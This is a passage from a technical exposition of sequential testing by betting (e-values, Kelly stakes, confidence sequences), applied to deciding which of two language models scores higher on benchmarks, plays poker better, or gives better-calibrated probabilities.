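Evaluators don't know θ, but staking too little is safer than staking too much. When θ = 0.65, half of Kelly's stake gives 74% of the maximum growth rate, while twice Kelly's stake makes growth slightly negative. Evaluators who only care about improvements above some minimum can therefore set the stake as if θ equaled that minimum, which maximizes growth in the worst case they care about. If the smallest win share of interest is 60%, the stake is 0.20. That is Kelly's stake if the true share is 60%, and it requires only 8 more results than Kelly's stake if the share is 65%.

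Another approach is to split the starting money among several stakes and let each part grow or shrink separately. The total is a valid measure of evidence because it is an average of valid ones. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) does this for language-model systems that keep revising themselves, splitting the money equally among stakes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. After 65 wins in 100, this mixture would be worth 41, against 97 for the best possible fixed stake. The total is always at least a third of what the best of the three stakes would earn alone, so mixing them loses at most log 3 = 1.10 in log wealth compared with that stake.

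A short list of stakes can also miss small improvements. At a stake of 0.1, wealth tends to shrink unless B wins more than 52.5% of disagreements, and larger stakes require an even higher win rate. Spreading the money evenly over all stakes from 0 to 1 removes this minimum, but wealth is then only about 23 after 65 wins in 100.

The evaluator can instead learn the stake from past results, by estimating θ and plugging the estimate into Kelly's rule. The estimate needs smoothing. After a single win, the raw win share is 100%, and Kelly's rule would stake everything. A common fix is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so that the estimate is (wins + 1)/(results + 2), and to stake nothing if this falls below ½. Suppose the results are win, win, loss, win:

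1. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the stake is 0 and wealth stays at 1.
2. After one win, the estimate is 2/3 and the stake 1/3. The second win raises wealth to 1.33.
3. The estimate is now 3/4 and the stake 1/2. The loss cuts wealth to 0.67.
4. The estimate drops to 3/5 and the stake to 0.2. The last win brings wealth to 0.80.

Without the floor at zero, this rule would produce exactly the same wealth as spreading the money evenly over all stakes from −1 to 1, where a negative stake is a bet on A.

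Learning how much to stake from the results lowers log wealth by about ½ log n after n results, for each quantity the evaluator has to estimate. With one quantity and 100 results, the loss is 2.3, or a factor of ten in wealth. This loss matters less as results accumulate, because log wealth grows in proportion to n. *The Certification Exponent* (2026), which uses logged data to test whether a new decision policy beats an old one, measured how fast the median stopping time rose as the error limit tightened. With a learned bet, the rate was within 10–16% of the theoretical best. Dividing the money between two strategies as a hedge lowered log wealth by log 2, which added at most 20 episodes to the test.

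*Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* (2026) proves that when the null hypothesis is true, well-designed betting strategies eventually lose all their wealth with probability one, while some inferior variants do not. Shrinking wealth is therefore not a sign that the evaluator chose the stakes badly.

### Broad null hypotheses

A bet against equal models also covers every case in which B is worse. With other null hypotheses, the case to bet against is less obvious. In general, the evaluator starts from a specific alternative Q, the distribution they expect if the null hypothesis is false. They then find P*, the distribution closest to Q in relative entropy among those in the null hypothesis and their mixtures. This step is called reverse information projection. The best bet pays Q's probability for the outcome divided by P*'s. If Q gives B a 65% chance, the closest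 chance that the null hypothesis allows is 50%, and the bet pays 1.3 or 0.7, as before.

Ramdas (2025), in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, a conference tutorial, gives an example without such an obvious answer. The null hypothesis is that a measurement z is as likely to be positive as negative at every size. This could describe the difference between two models' scores from a human grader if the models were interchangeable. The closest such distribution to Q is the average of Q and its mirror image, so the bet pays

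2q(z) / (q(z) + q(−z))

If the evaluator assigns probability 0.3 to B leading by two points and 0.1 to B trailing by two points, the bet pays 1.5 if B leads by two and 0.5 if B trails by two.

According to *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (2024), a best bet of this kind exists for any null hypothesis and alternative. If the alternative is right, no other valid bet has a higher growth rate. In some problems, though, P* is a generalised distribution whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

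The method has practical drawbacks. The evaluator has to commit to an alternative, or to a mixture of several, and a poor choice slows the growth of the evidence. The method can also require a lot of computation. Koolen and Grünwald worked out a version that allows stopping at any time, but even after they simplified it, the number of unknowns grew exponentially with the number of results. If the evaluator computes the projection for a fixed batch of questions, the result may not be valid if testing stops partway through the batch, but multiplying the e-values of successive batches is safe.

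The constant-accuracy example in the previous section used universal inference, a simpler method that compares the evaluator's predictions with whichever distribution in the null hypothesis fits the data best. The evaluator can always stop at any time with this method, but on a fixed amount of data it never gives stronger evidence than the projection if both use the same alternative.

### Scores between 0 and 1

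Graders often award partial credit, so results are not always wins and losses. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, handle any result x between 0 and 1 and test the claim that its mean is m. Each bet multiplies wealth as follows:

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(xₙ − m)), with λₙ between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m

A positive stake is a bet that the mean is above m, and a negative stake is a bet that it is below m. The limits on λ keep wealth from going negative. If the mean is m, then x − m averages zero and the bet is fair, whatever the shape of the distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for this claim has this form, so the tester only has to choose the stakes.

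A score difference d between −1 and 1 fits the formula if x = (d + 1)/2 and m = ½. Then x − m is d/2, so a stake of 0.60 on this scale is the same bet as 0.30 on the earlier one.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compare several rules for choosing the stake. In the table, μ̂ and σ̂² are the mean and variance of the results so far, and the next result is number t. The times are for testing 1,000 values of m on 1,000 results with a laptop, so testing a single m takes a small fraction of the time listed.

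| Rule | Stake on the next result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GRAPA | the constant stake that would have earned the most on past results | 197 |
| Approximate GRAPA | (μ̂ − m)/(σ̂² + (μ̂ − m)²) | 0.35 |
| Lower bound on wealth | as above, with an extra term in the denominator that makes the stake smaller | 0.25 |
| Online Newton step | the last stake, moved in the direction that would have earned more | 12 |
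| Hedged grid | money spread over 20 fixed stakes in each direction | 1.4 |
| Hedged capital | half the money on "above m" and half on "below m", with stakes of √(2 log(2/α)/(σ̂² t log(t + 1))) | 0.25 |

The approximate GRAPA formula sets a larger stake when the average result is far from m and when the results vary little. For wins, losses and ties, it is Kelly's rule with the estimated win share. To avoid staking everything on one result, bettors usually cap the stake at half or three quarters of the largest amount permitted. In simulations with 1,000 results, the rules that aim directly at growing wealth performed much alike, which favours the ones that need less computation.

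### A comparison of betting procedures

Durand and Wintenberger (2025) compared four procedures at α = 0.05 in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*. They simulated each setting 500 times, with up to 1,000 results per run, and recorded the average time to rejection, counting a run without a rejection as 1,000.

One procedure, the Hoeffding bet, multiplies wealth by exp(λx − λ²D²/8), where D is the width of the range of possible results. The term λ²D²/8 is set as if results varied as much as that range allows. The other three procedures multiply wealth by 1 + λx and differ in how they choose the stake λ. The exponentially weighted average moves money toward the directions that have earned the most. The online Newton step adjusts the last stake, as in the table above. The two-step method first picks a direction and then decides how much to stake on it.

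In the first two experiments, each result was a list of several numbers, and the advantage to be found shrank over time:

- When the advantage pointed in a fixed direction, the Hoeffding bet could reject only if the advantage shrank more slowly than 1/√t. The other procedures could detect faster-shrinking ones.
- When the direction of the advantage rotated once every 100 results, only the online Newton step still rejected the null hypothesis at the fastest rates of shrinkage. It took 330 milliseconds per result, against less than 0.1 for the others.

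The last experiment is closest to a comparison of two AI models. It repeats a simulation by Henzi and Ziegel in which two forecasters predict a yes-or-no event and one of them has more recent information. Their test needs a guess at the true probability, and they suggest using a weighted average of the two forecasts. The test was the fastest of all when the better forecaster, whose forecast was the true probability here, got all the weight, but it had no power when the worse one got half the weight or more. The exponentially weighted average and the online Newton step need no such guess, and did about as well as an average over several guesses.

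Durand and Wintenberger found that none of the three ways of choosing λ was best overall. In the forecasting experiment, the exponentially weighted average amounted to a constant stake of ½, the largest the procedures allowed. The ideal stake was probably above that cap, so a more sophisticated rule had little to gain. For a single score difference between two models, a learned stake that takes little compute looks like a sensible default. A strong prior guess about the size of the difference can speed up the test, but it is best to bet only part of the money on it.

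### From bets to a range of plausible values

The bounded-mean bet can also estimate a model's accuracy. The evaluator plays a separate game against every m between 0 and 1, using the same results and starting each game with wealth 1. After each result, the evaluator keeps every m whose game has wealth below 20 and rejects the rest. The remaining values form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals such that, with probability at least 95%, every interval contains the true mean. Only the game against the true mean can lead the evaluator to reject it, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of games.

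Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. In every game, the evaluator bets using the smoothed probability from above that the next answer will be right, θ̂ = (right answers + 1)/(answers + 2). In the game against m, a right answer multiplies wealth by θ̂/m and a wrong one multiplies it by (1 − θ̂)/(1 − m). This is the bounded-mean bet with a stake of (θ̂ − m)/(m(1 − m)). After 100 answers, wealth is 427 in the game against an accuracy of 0.5, so the evaluator rejects that value. Wealth is 0.99 against 0.6 and 0.11 against 0.7, so the evaluator keeps both. The table shows the range of values kept, next to an ordinary 95% interval, which is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance.

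| Right answers | Confidence sequence | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.37 to 0.92 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| 700 of 1,000 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The confidence sequence is 1.4 to 1.8 times as wide, but the evaluator can read it after every answer. The evaluator may also permanently discard a value of m once the wealth in its game reaches 20, even if that wealth later falls. Discarding values this way can only narrow the range.

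Scores that vary less than right-or-wrong answers allow larger stakes, which narrows the intervals. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations, the hedged capital rule roughly matched older anytime-valid methods on coin tosses and clearly beat them on skewed scores with little variation. In rare cases, approximate GRAPA can leave a gap in the middle of the kept values, while both hedged rules always produce a single interval.

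## Which of two models answers more questions correctly?

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B right | 620 | 130 |
| B wrong | 70 | 180 |

B's accuracy is 75% and A's is 69%. The lead of six percentage points comes entirely from the 200 questions that only one model got right. B alone got 130 right and A alone got 70, and (130 − 70)/1,000 = 0.06. If the other 800 questions had been harder, with both models right on 320 and wrong on 480, both accuracies would be 30 points lower but the lead would be the same. The questions on which the models agree therefore don't help determine which is better. Statisticians call the questions on which they differ discordant, and the psychologist Quinn McNemar built an ordinary significance test on them in 1947.

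B is more accurate than A exactly when it is right on more than half of the discordant questions, so the test can use the even-odds bet from earlier. The evaluator asks both models the questions in random order, multiplies wealth by 1 + λ when only B is right and by 1 − λ when only A is right, and rejects the null hypothesis if wealth reaches 20.

In the example, an evaluator with a stake of 0.3 would end with 1.3¹³⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰ ≈ 9,300 and could have stopped long before the last question. An evaluator who has no idea which model is better can put half the money on each, which requires about 15 extra discordant questions at this stake.

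### How many questions the test needs

With Kelly's stake, the gambler needs about 66 discordant questions on average if B wins 65% of them. If 20% of all questions are discordant, B's lead is 20% × (0.65 − 0.35) = 6 percentage points, and the evaluator needs about 66/0.20 = 330 questions in total.

More generally, let r be the share of discordant questions and δ be B's lead. B then wins a share ½ + δ/(2r) of the discordant questions, so Kelly's stake is δ/r. When δ is small compared with r, log wealth grows by about δ²/(2r) per question, and reaching 20 takes roughly

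2 × log 20 × r/δ² ≈ 6r/δ² questions

The table uses the exact growth rate and rounds the results.

| B's lead | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 160 | 330 | 660 |
| 4 points | 360 | 740 | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

These averages are for an evaluator who happens to choose the ideal stake. One who has to learn the stake from the results needs more questions. Individual runs also vary a lot. With a six-point lead and 20% discordance, roughly one run in 20 finishes within 90 questions and another one in 20 takes more than 850.

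The number of questions needed to tell two models apart depends on how often they disagree, as well as on the size of the lead. Two pairs of neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro ranking from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* have similar leads, 1.73 and 1.88 points, but a fixed-size test with 80% power needs about 780 questions for the first pair and 5,800 for the second. These figures imply that one model is right and the other wrong on about 3% of questions for the first pair and 26% for the second. When two models rarely disagree, a small lead means that most of the disagreements favoured the same model, which is strong evidence.

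An evaluator therefore needs an estimate of r to plan a run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists measured discordance rates for eleven families of benchmarks. For others, including the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, it recommends first measuring the rate on the two models being compared. It also recommends that evaluators fix the margin they care about before running anything.

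Many leads on real leaderboards are too small to confirm with the benchmarks used. The same resolution study compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for a total of 40 pairwise comparisons. A larger benchmark would have been needed for all seven comparisons with gaps of up to two points, four of the ten with gaps between two and five points, and none of the 23 with wider gaps. Testing by betting does not remove the need for more questions when models are close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, warns that early stopping saves little in such cases because the comparison may take almost the full benchmark.

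### Apparent leads on small test sets

In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao used a betting test to compare different ways of running the same model. A system could answer immediately, sample several answers, branch out when its confidence was low, or decline to answer. An answer counted only if it was right and arrived before a deadline. Gao replayed recorded outputs of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, on four sets of tasks (GSM8K, BBH, ARC and CoLA). The leading method changed with the task and the deadline, but no comparison reached a wealth of 20. The highest was 3.675, which came from three discordant prompts out of 120.

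Three discordant prompts are too few to pass 20. A bet at even odds can at most double the money, so even a gambler who staked everything and won each time would end with 2³ = 8 times the starting money. The gambler must win on at least five discordant prompts to pass 20. An ordinary one-sided test on the same data is also not significant at the 0.05 level, since three heads in three tosses has a p-value of 0.125.

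The leading method was probably ahead on all three prompts where the methods disagreed, because at any constant stake two wins and a loss leave wealth below 1.2. A leaderboard would show this as a 2.5-point lead. With so few disagreements, 120 prompts could not have settled the question. If disagreements kept arriving at the same rate and favoring the same method, a gambler with a stake of 0.5 would need eight of them, or about 320 prompts. Gao also calculated the cutoff for protecting the whole grid of methods, tasks and deadlines against a single false claim. Reaching that cutoff, 1,440, takes at least eleven straight wins.

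The opposite mistake is to act on every apparent lead. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if the score on a small test set goes up. PACE replaces this "greedy" rule with the discordant-question bet, using a stake of 0.5 and a cutoff of 20. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the test set had 40 GSM8K questions. ZayxShawn checked each accepted change on 120 fresh questions.

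In one experiment, the agent started with a harmful instruction, and removing it was the only large improvement available. The greedy rule accepted three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the fresh questions. PACE accepted only the removal and used about 18% fewer evaluations. In another experiment, no real improvement was available and the models' answers were partly random. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

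The evidence comes from three to five runs per setting, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments. PACE works best for large gains. At a stake of 0.5, wealth cannot reach 20 before the eighth win, so if the agent sees each question once, a change has to lead by at least eight questions out of 40, or 20 points. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, the greedy rule gained all of it on average, while PACE gained about 14 points. The 5% limit applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tests hundreds of useless changes should still expect to accept a few.

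### Partial credit and whole score distributions

If graders award partial credit, the evaluator can place the same bet on the score difference dₙ. The rule of thumb for the number of questions still works if v, the average squared difference, replaces r. With right-or-wrong scores, the squared difference is 1 on discordant questions and 0 elsewhere, so v equals r.

Graded scores can make the test much faster. Suppose the models' scores differ on 80% of questions, always by 0.25, and B scores higher on 65% of those. The lead is again six points, but v is 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05, so the evaluator needs about 83 questions instead of the 330 needed with right-or-wrong scoring. The ideal stake here is 1.2, above the permitted maximum of 1. Using a stake of 1 adds only a question or two, but when the possible scores have wider limits, as in the poker games below, the cap slows the test severely.

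An average can also hide differences that matter to an evaluator. If A always earns half credit, while B earns full credit on half the questions and nothing on the rest, their averages are equal and a bet on the average has no expected profit. In *Betting on Bets*, Arnold, Choe and colleagues (2026) test the whole distribution of scores. They pick a pass mark and run the discordant-question bet on it. B wins if its score is above the mark and A's is not, and nobody wins if both pass or both fail. They divide the money among many pass marks and add up what each part earns. The null hypothesis is that, at every mark, B is no more likely than A to score above it, in which case statisticians say that A's scores stochastically dominate B's.

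In the example, at a pass mark of 0.5, B passes half the time and A never does, so B passes and A fails on every discordant question. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that B has an advantage at some pass mark. A also has one, at 0.25, and a separate test would find it. The method also suits ratings from 1 to 5, where the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 may not be worth the same. In simulations by Arnold and colleagues, older tests of stochastic dominance gave too many false positives under continuous monitoring. The betting test's false positive rate stayed within its limit, and when the null hypothesis was false, the test took no longer on average than the best of the older tests.

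### A finite benchmark in random order

So far, the questions have been a sample from a larger population. Often, though, an evaluator only wants to know which model would score higher on a particular benchmark, without running all of it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat the scores on all N questions as fixed numbers that the evaluator uncovers one at a time. Only the order is random, so the error guarantee depends on the evaluator drawing the questions at random.

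The test can favour the wrong model if the questions stay in the benchmark's original order. On MMLU-Pro, two neighbouring models in the resolution study are 6.61 points apart, but much of the gap comes from particular subjects. If an evaluator ran such a benchmark subject by subject, the wealth could pass 20 in a subject that favours the model with the lower overall score. Running many questions in parallel also returns results in a non-random order, because short answers finish first. The evaluator should draw a random order beforehand and place the bets in that order, even if this means waiting for a slow answer.

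Sampling without replacement also changes the fair price. The null hypothesis says that B's total lead over all N questions is at most zero. If B is ahead by S questions before question n, then A has to win back at least S on the N − n + 1 questions that remain, so the average difference on those can be at most mₙ = −S/(N − n + 1). The bet becomes

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(dₙ − mₙ))

with λₙ between 0 and 1/(1 + mₙ). Suppose B is ahead by 30 after 500 of 1,000 questions. The null hypothesis then requires an average of −0.06 or lower on the rest. At a stake of 0.3, wealth grows by a factor of 1.318 if only B is right and shrinks by a factor of 0.718 if only A is right. Ties now matter as well. Each one raises wealth by 1.8%, because it uses up one of A's remaining chances to catch up. If B is ever ahead by more questions than remain, the null hypothesis is impossible and the evaluator can stop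 with certainty.

The gambler's advantage per question equals B's total lead on the full benchmark divided by the number of questions left, so it grows throughout the run. If the evaluator raises the stake to match, a test that would take n questions from an unlimited supply takes only about n/(1 + n/N) on a benchmark of N questions. With 1,000 questions in the benchmark, detecting a six-point lead takes about 250 questions instead of 330, and detecting a two-point lead takes about 750 instead of 3,000.

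This saving comes with a narrower claim, which does not cover new questions. A two-point lead on 1,000 questions means 20 more correct answers, for example 110 wins to 90. An ordinary test of whether that lead would carry over to new questions of the same kind gives a p-value of about 0.09. An evaluator who cares about new questions should use the earlier bet and collect more questions.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) had already derived intervals that take advantage of a finite population in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*. In their later simulations, the betting version matched or clearly beat those intervals. Harold Kaplan proposed a related bet for election audits, where officials check paper ballots in random order. The fixed end of the run may also allow a cutoff below 20, because a cutoff of 20 protects even runs that never end. In *Pooling Sequential Evidence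 Across Hypotheses*, Dubey and Huo (2026) could lower the cutoffs by 40% to 52% for clinical trial designs with a maximum number of patients.

### Taking the luck out of games

Asking both models the same questions removes one kind of luck, since neither model can get an easier set. In the 40 comparisons of open models above, this pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Games such as poker still involve a lot of luck. Poker is an imperfect-information game because players can't see each other's cards, and a good player often loses because of the deal. Hands played by language-model agents also cost $0.07 to $0.30 each.

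*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines a correction for luck with confidence sequences. The correction comes from *AIVAT* (2016), which cut the standard deviation of poker results to a third and so needed about a tenth as many hands. AIVAT uses a value function, a formula or model that estimates how much a position is worth. For example, the value function might rate the agent's position at +12 chips if the next card is a heart, which has a 20% chance, and at −3 chips otherwise. The average over the possible cards is 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. To correct for luck, the evaluator subtracts 12 chips from the agent's result if a heart comes and adds 3 chips otherwise.

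The corrections average zero because they use the true probabilities of the cards, so a bad value function leaves more luck in the result but cannot bias it. The evaluator can also correct for the agent's own random choices if their probabilities are known, but not for the opponent's. The value function may learn from earlier hands in the run as long as the evaluator fixes it before each new hand, the same rule that applies to stakes. In Leduc hold'em, a small game, a value function that learned during the run needed 26% fewer hands to reach the tightest precision target than one that never changed.

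Li and colleagues tested the method on 71,439 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, played by 15 language-model agents. The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. They then counted how many hands it took to estimate each agent's average winnings to within one big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. With an interval that relies on the bell curve, this took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it. With an exact interval based on betting, it took only 1.37 times as many.

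The exact interval gains so little because its guarantee depends on the largest possible win or loss. Players started each hand with 200 big blinds, and the method caps the stake at half. Together these mean that the interval's half-width after n hands is at least

4 × 200 × log(2/0.05)/n ≈ 2,950/n

so the evaluator must play at least 2,950 hands to reach one big blind, even if luck disappears completely. The figure of 200 is also a limit only on the uncorrected results, because a correction can push a result beyond it. Li and colleagues could derive a strict limit for corrected results only in Leduc hold'em, where the rules keep them within 117 chips.

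The bell-curve interval needs fewer hands partly because its guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 agents with no true advantage or disadvantage and checked their results after every hand, up to 5,000 hands. An ordinary 95% interval produced a false claim for 61% of the agents. The bell-curve interval designed for continuous monitoring did so for 10.4%, about twice the intended rate. The exact interval produced no false claims, although its limits came from the simulated results themselves. The 74-fold saving therefore applies to screening agents, where a false positive rate of 10% may be acceptable. The bell-curve interval needed a median of 57 corrected hands, or $4 to $17 of computing, to estimate an agent's winnings to within half a big blind. An evaluator who needs the strict 5% limit has to pay for at least 2,950 hands, which cost $200 to $900, for an estimate half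 as precise.

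## Which of two models gives better probabilities?

When two models state probabilities, an evaluator can bet one model's forecasts against the other's. Suppose model A gives an event a probability p = 0.6 and model B gives it q = 0.8. A's forecast sets the odds, and the evaluator bets as if B's forecast were right. The bet multiplies wealth by

- q/p = 1.333 if the event happens
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 0.5 if it does not

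If A's probability is correct, the expected factor is 0.6 × 1.333 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. After many events, the wealth is a likelihood ratio, the probability B gave to everything that happened divided by the probability A gave to it. Its logarithm is A's total logarithmic penalty minus B's, so wealth reaches 20 exactly when B's total penalty is log 20 = 3.00 lower than A's.

The null hypothesis of this test is that A's probabilities are the true ones, not that A forecasts better than B. The test can therefore reject it even when B is the worse forecaster. If the true chance is 0.65, A's forecast is off by 0.05 and B's by 0.15, and A has the better expected Brier and logarithmic scores. Yet the expected factor is 0.65 × 1.333 + 0.35 × 0.5 ≈ 1.04. In an endless run of such events, wealth reaches 20 in more than one run in six, although the evaluator wanted to limit wrong verdicts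 to one in 20.

The likelihood ratio does test one claim about relative quality, that A's forecast is at least as good as B's under every proper scoring rule. Henzi and Ziegel show that it is the fastest-growing bet against this claim. If A forecasts 0.6 and B forecasts 0.8, the claim is true only when the event's real chance is 0.6 or lower, so it is easy to refute. Most evaluators care about one scoring rule and need a bet that is fair whenever A is at least as good as B under that rule.

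### A bet on the difference in scores

Let d be A's penalty minus B's, so that a positive d favours B. Under the Brier score, d is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it does not. B has the better expected score only if the true probability is above 0.7, halfway between the two forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel's e-value is

E = 1 + λ × d/m, with λ between 0 and 1

where m is what B loses to A if the outcome goes against B, here 0.28. Dividing by m means that a stake of 1 risks everything and no more. They prove that any e-value that is fair when A is at least as good, and has an expected profit whenever B is better, must have this form.

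To choose λ, the evaluator guesses the true probability. If the guess is B's own 0.8, the growth-maximising stake is one third, and the bet multiplies wealth by 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.143 if the event happens and by 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.667 if it does not. The bet is still a likelihood ratio, but the price is now the probability at which the two forecasts are equally good, instead of A's forecast. At a true probability of 0.7, the expected factor is 0.7 × 1.143 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 1.

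That point is slightly different under other scoring rules. The table includes the spherical score, a third proper rule, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Scoring rule | A is at least as good up to a true probability of | Factor if the event happens | Factor if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.693 | 1.154 | 0.652 |
| Brier | 0.700 | 1.143 | 0.667 |
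| Logarithmic | 0.707 | 1.132 | 0.682 |
| Every proper rule at once | 0.600 | 1.333 | 0.500 |

The Brier bet tests the claim that evaluators care about, but it takes longer than the likelihood ratio. If B's probability of 0.8 is exactly right for every event, the Brier bet needs about 116 events to reach 20, and the likelihood ratio needs about 33.

The gambler's guess at the true chance also matters. If the true chance is 0.75, B is still the better forecaster, but a gambler who bets as if it were 0.8 has a growth rate slightly below zero. A guess of 0.75 gives positive growth, but so slowly that the test needs nearly 500 events. Henzi and Ziegel therefore suggest betting on an average of the two forecasts, with more weight on B's. In their simulations, these averages had nearly as much power as the true probability, while B's forecast was clearly weaker. When B was only slightly better,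 the averages had more power than the true probability. This can happen because betting on the true probability maximises long-run growth, not the chance of reaching 20 within 600 events.

The evaluator may also skip some events, as long as the decision to skip depends only on what is known when the models make their forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel do this to compare rain warnings, betting only on days when at least one forecast puts the chance of heavy rain at 50% or more. Someone comparing two language models could bet only on questions where one of them is confident.

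### Better every time or better on average

Multiplying these e-values over many events gives a valid test of the strong null hypothesis, which is that B is no better than A on any single occasion. Rejecting it shows that B was better at some point, which may not be surprising. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster whose expected score is better by 0.1 every seventh day and worse by 1 on the other six. The strong null hypothesis is false, and a gambler who bets only on the seventh day can make money over time. But over the week the forecaster is worse by an average of 0.84 a day.

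Most people who ask which model is better mean better on average. The weak null hypothesis is that, at every moment, B has been no better on average so far. It allows B to do better on some days, so it is harder to reject. It is true in the example.

The strong null hypothesis is still useful in some comparisons. Henzi and Ziegel recommend it for comparing a new method with an established one, because the new method should at least beat the old one in some situations. Choe and Ramdas accept it when one forecaster is a more elaborate version of the other, since the extra information might plausibly help every time or never. When two models are unrelated, hardly anyone believes the strong null hypothesis even before testing it.

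To test the weak one, Choe and Ramdas set up a game like Shafer's. In each round, both forecasters state a probability. Reality then picks the true probability, possibly after seeing the forecasts, but the players see only the outcome. Reality may change its behaviour partway through, and the forecasters may use any information except the future.

The quantity of interest is Δₜ, the average expected score difference over the first t rounds, calculated with the true probabilities. With forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 and a true probability of 0.75, for example, a round contributes 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.02 to the sum. Nobody can observe Δₜ, but the average of the actual differences d estimates it without bias. For Brier scores, their e-process is

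Wₜ = exp(λ × Σd − ψ(λ) × Vₜ), with ψ(λ) = (−log(1 − 2λ) − 2λ)/4 and λ from 0 up to but not including ½

Here Σd is B's total lead, and Vₜ is the sum of the squared distances between each difference and the average of the earlier ones. The first term raises log wealth when B leads, and the second lowers it more when the differences vary more. Suppose B leads by an average of 0.02 per event over 1,000 events and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, so Vₜ is about 40. At λ = 0.25, log wealth is 0.25 × 20 − 0.0483 × 40 = 3.07, and wealth is 21.5. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the same lead would give a wealth of about 0.07.

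The test works because λ never changes. If the evaluator knew the true expected differences, subtracting them from the results would give a fair game, whatever pattern they followed. With a constant λ, this means subtracting λ times their sum, which is never positive under the weak null hypothesis, so leaving it out can only lower the wealth. A gambler who raised the stake on seventh days would lose this protection, because the sum of stake times expected difference could be positive even when the sum of the expected differences is negative. Henzi and Ziegel's e-value changes its stake in the same way, since it divides by a different m on each event. The simpler bet from earlier sections, which multiplies wealth by 1 + λd, also tests the weak null hypothesis if λ stays fixed.

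Choe and Ramdas avoid picking a single λ by dividing the money among a continuous range of constant values. The total wealth then has an exact formula, and the evaluator only has to choose in advance the amount of variation V at which the test should work best.

The same calculation also gives an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence for Δₜ. It is centred on the average lead so far, and its width depends on the observed variation, so it is usually narrower than one built from the Hoeffding bet. The sequence allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so B's lead counts as established when the wealth passes 40. An e-value measures only the strength of the evidence, not the size of the lead, so the interval is more useful for deciding whether a better model is worth its price.

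### How the methods did on simulated and real forecasts

Econometricians usually compare forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995. It divides the average score difference by an estimate of its standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring differences, and compares the result with the bell curve. The test assumes that the average difference and the correlations stay constant over time. The Giacomini–White test, published in 2006, checks whether one forecaster was predictably better given what was known when the forecast was made. It allows conditions to change, but it requires that forecasters use only a fixed-length window of past data and that events far apart in time be nearly unrelated. Both tests need a large sample whose size is fixed in advance.

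Choe and Ramdas simulated an optimist and a pessimist whose forecasts were always equally far from the truth, and checked the results continuously. The simulation met the assumptions of both the Diebold–Mariano and Giacomini–White tests. The share of runs in which the test had wrongly favored one forecaster at least once passed 5% after roughly 100 outcomes for Diebold–Mariano and about 1,000 for Giacomini–White, and it kept rising for both. The confidence sequence's error rate stayed within its limit.

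A harder simulation had 10,000 outcomes whose true probability jumped several times, and the lead passed from one forecaster to the other. An ordinary interval, recalculated after each outcome, was narrower than the confidence sequence, but the chance that it had missed the true average at least once rose far above 5%. The confidence sequence never missed, so it was more cautious than it needed to be. The evidence for one forecaster stayed below 1 for the first 2,000 outcomes, grew large over the next 4,000, and fell below 1 again after the lead reversed. An evaluator who stopped at outcome 5,000 could have correctly said that this forecaster had been better so far, but not that it would stay better. Choe and Ramdas stress that the method measures only past performance. It assumes nothing about Reality, so anyone who extends the result to future questions has to assume that the future will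 resemble the past.

Their largest real dataset covers 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They used it to compare forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for its statistical forecasts, with the probabilities implied by bookmakers' closing odds. The odds were better, with an e-value of 2,979 against the claim that they were no better. The 95% interval put their Brier score between 0.0006 and 0.0027 below FiveThirtyEight's. That gap is small even for baseball, where the odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.007 to 0.011. The confidence sequence consistently favored the odds only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons.

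Much smaller samples are nearly useless for detecting differences of this size. Choe and Ramdas list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary Washington fan who never gave the team less than a 60% chance. The fan's average Brier score comes to 0.274, better than the odds (0.295) and FiveThirtyEight (0.302).

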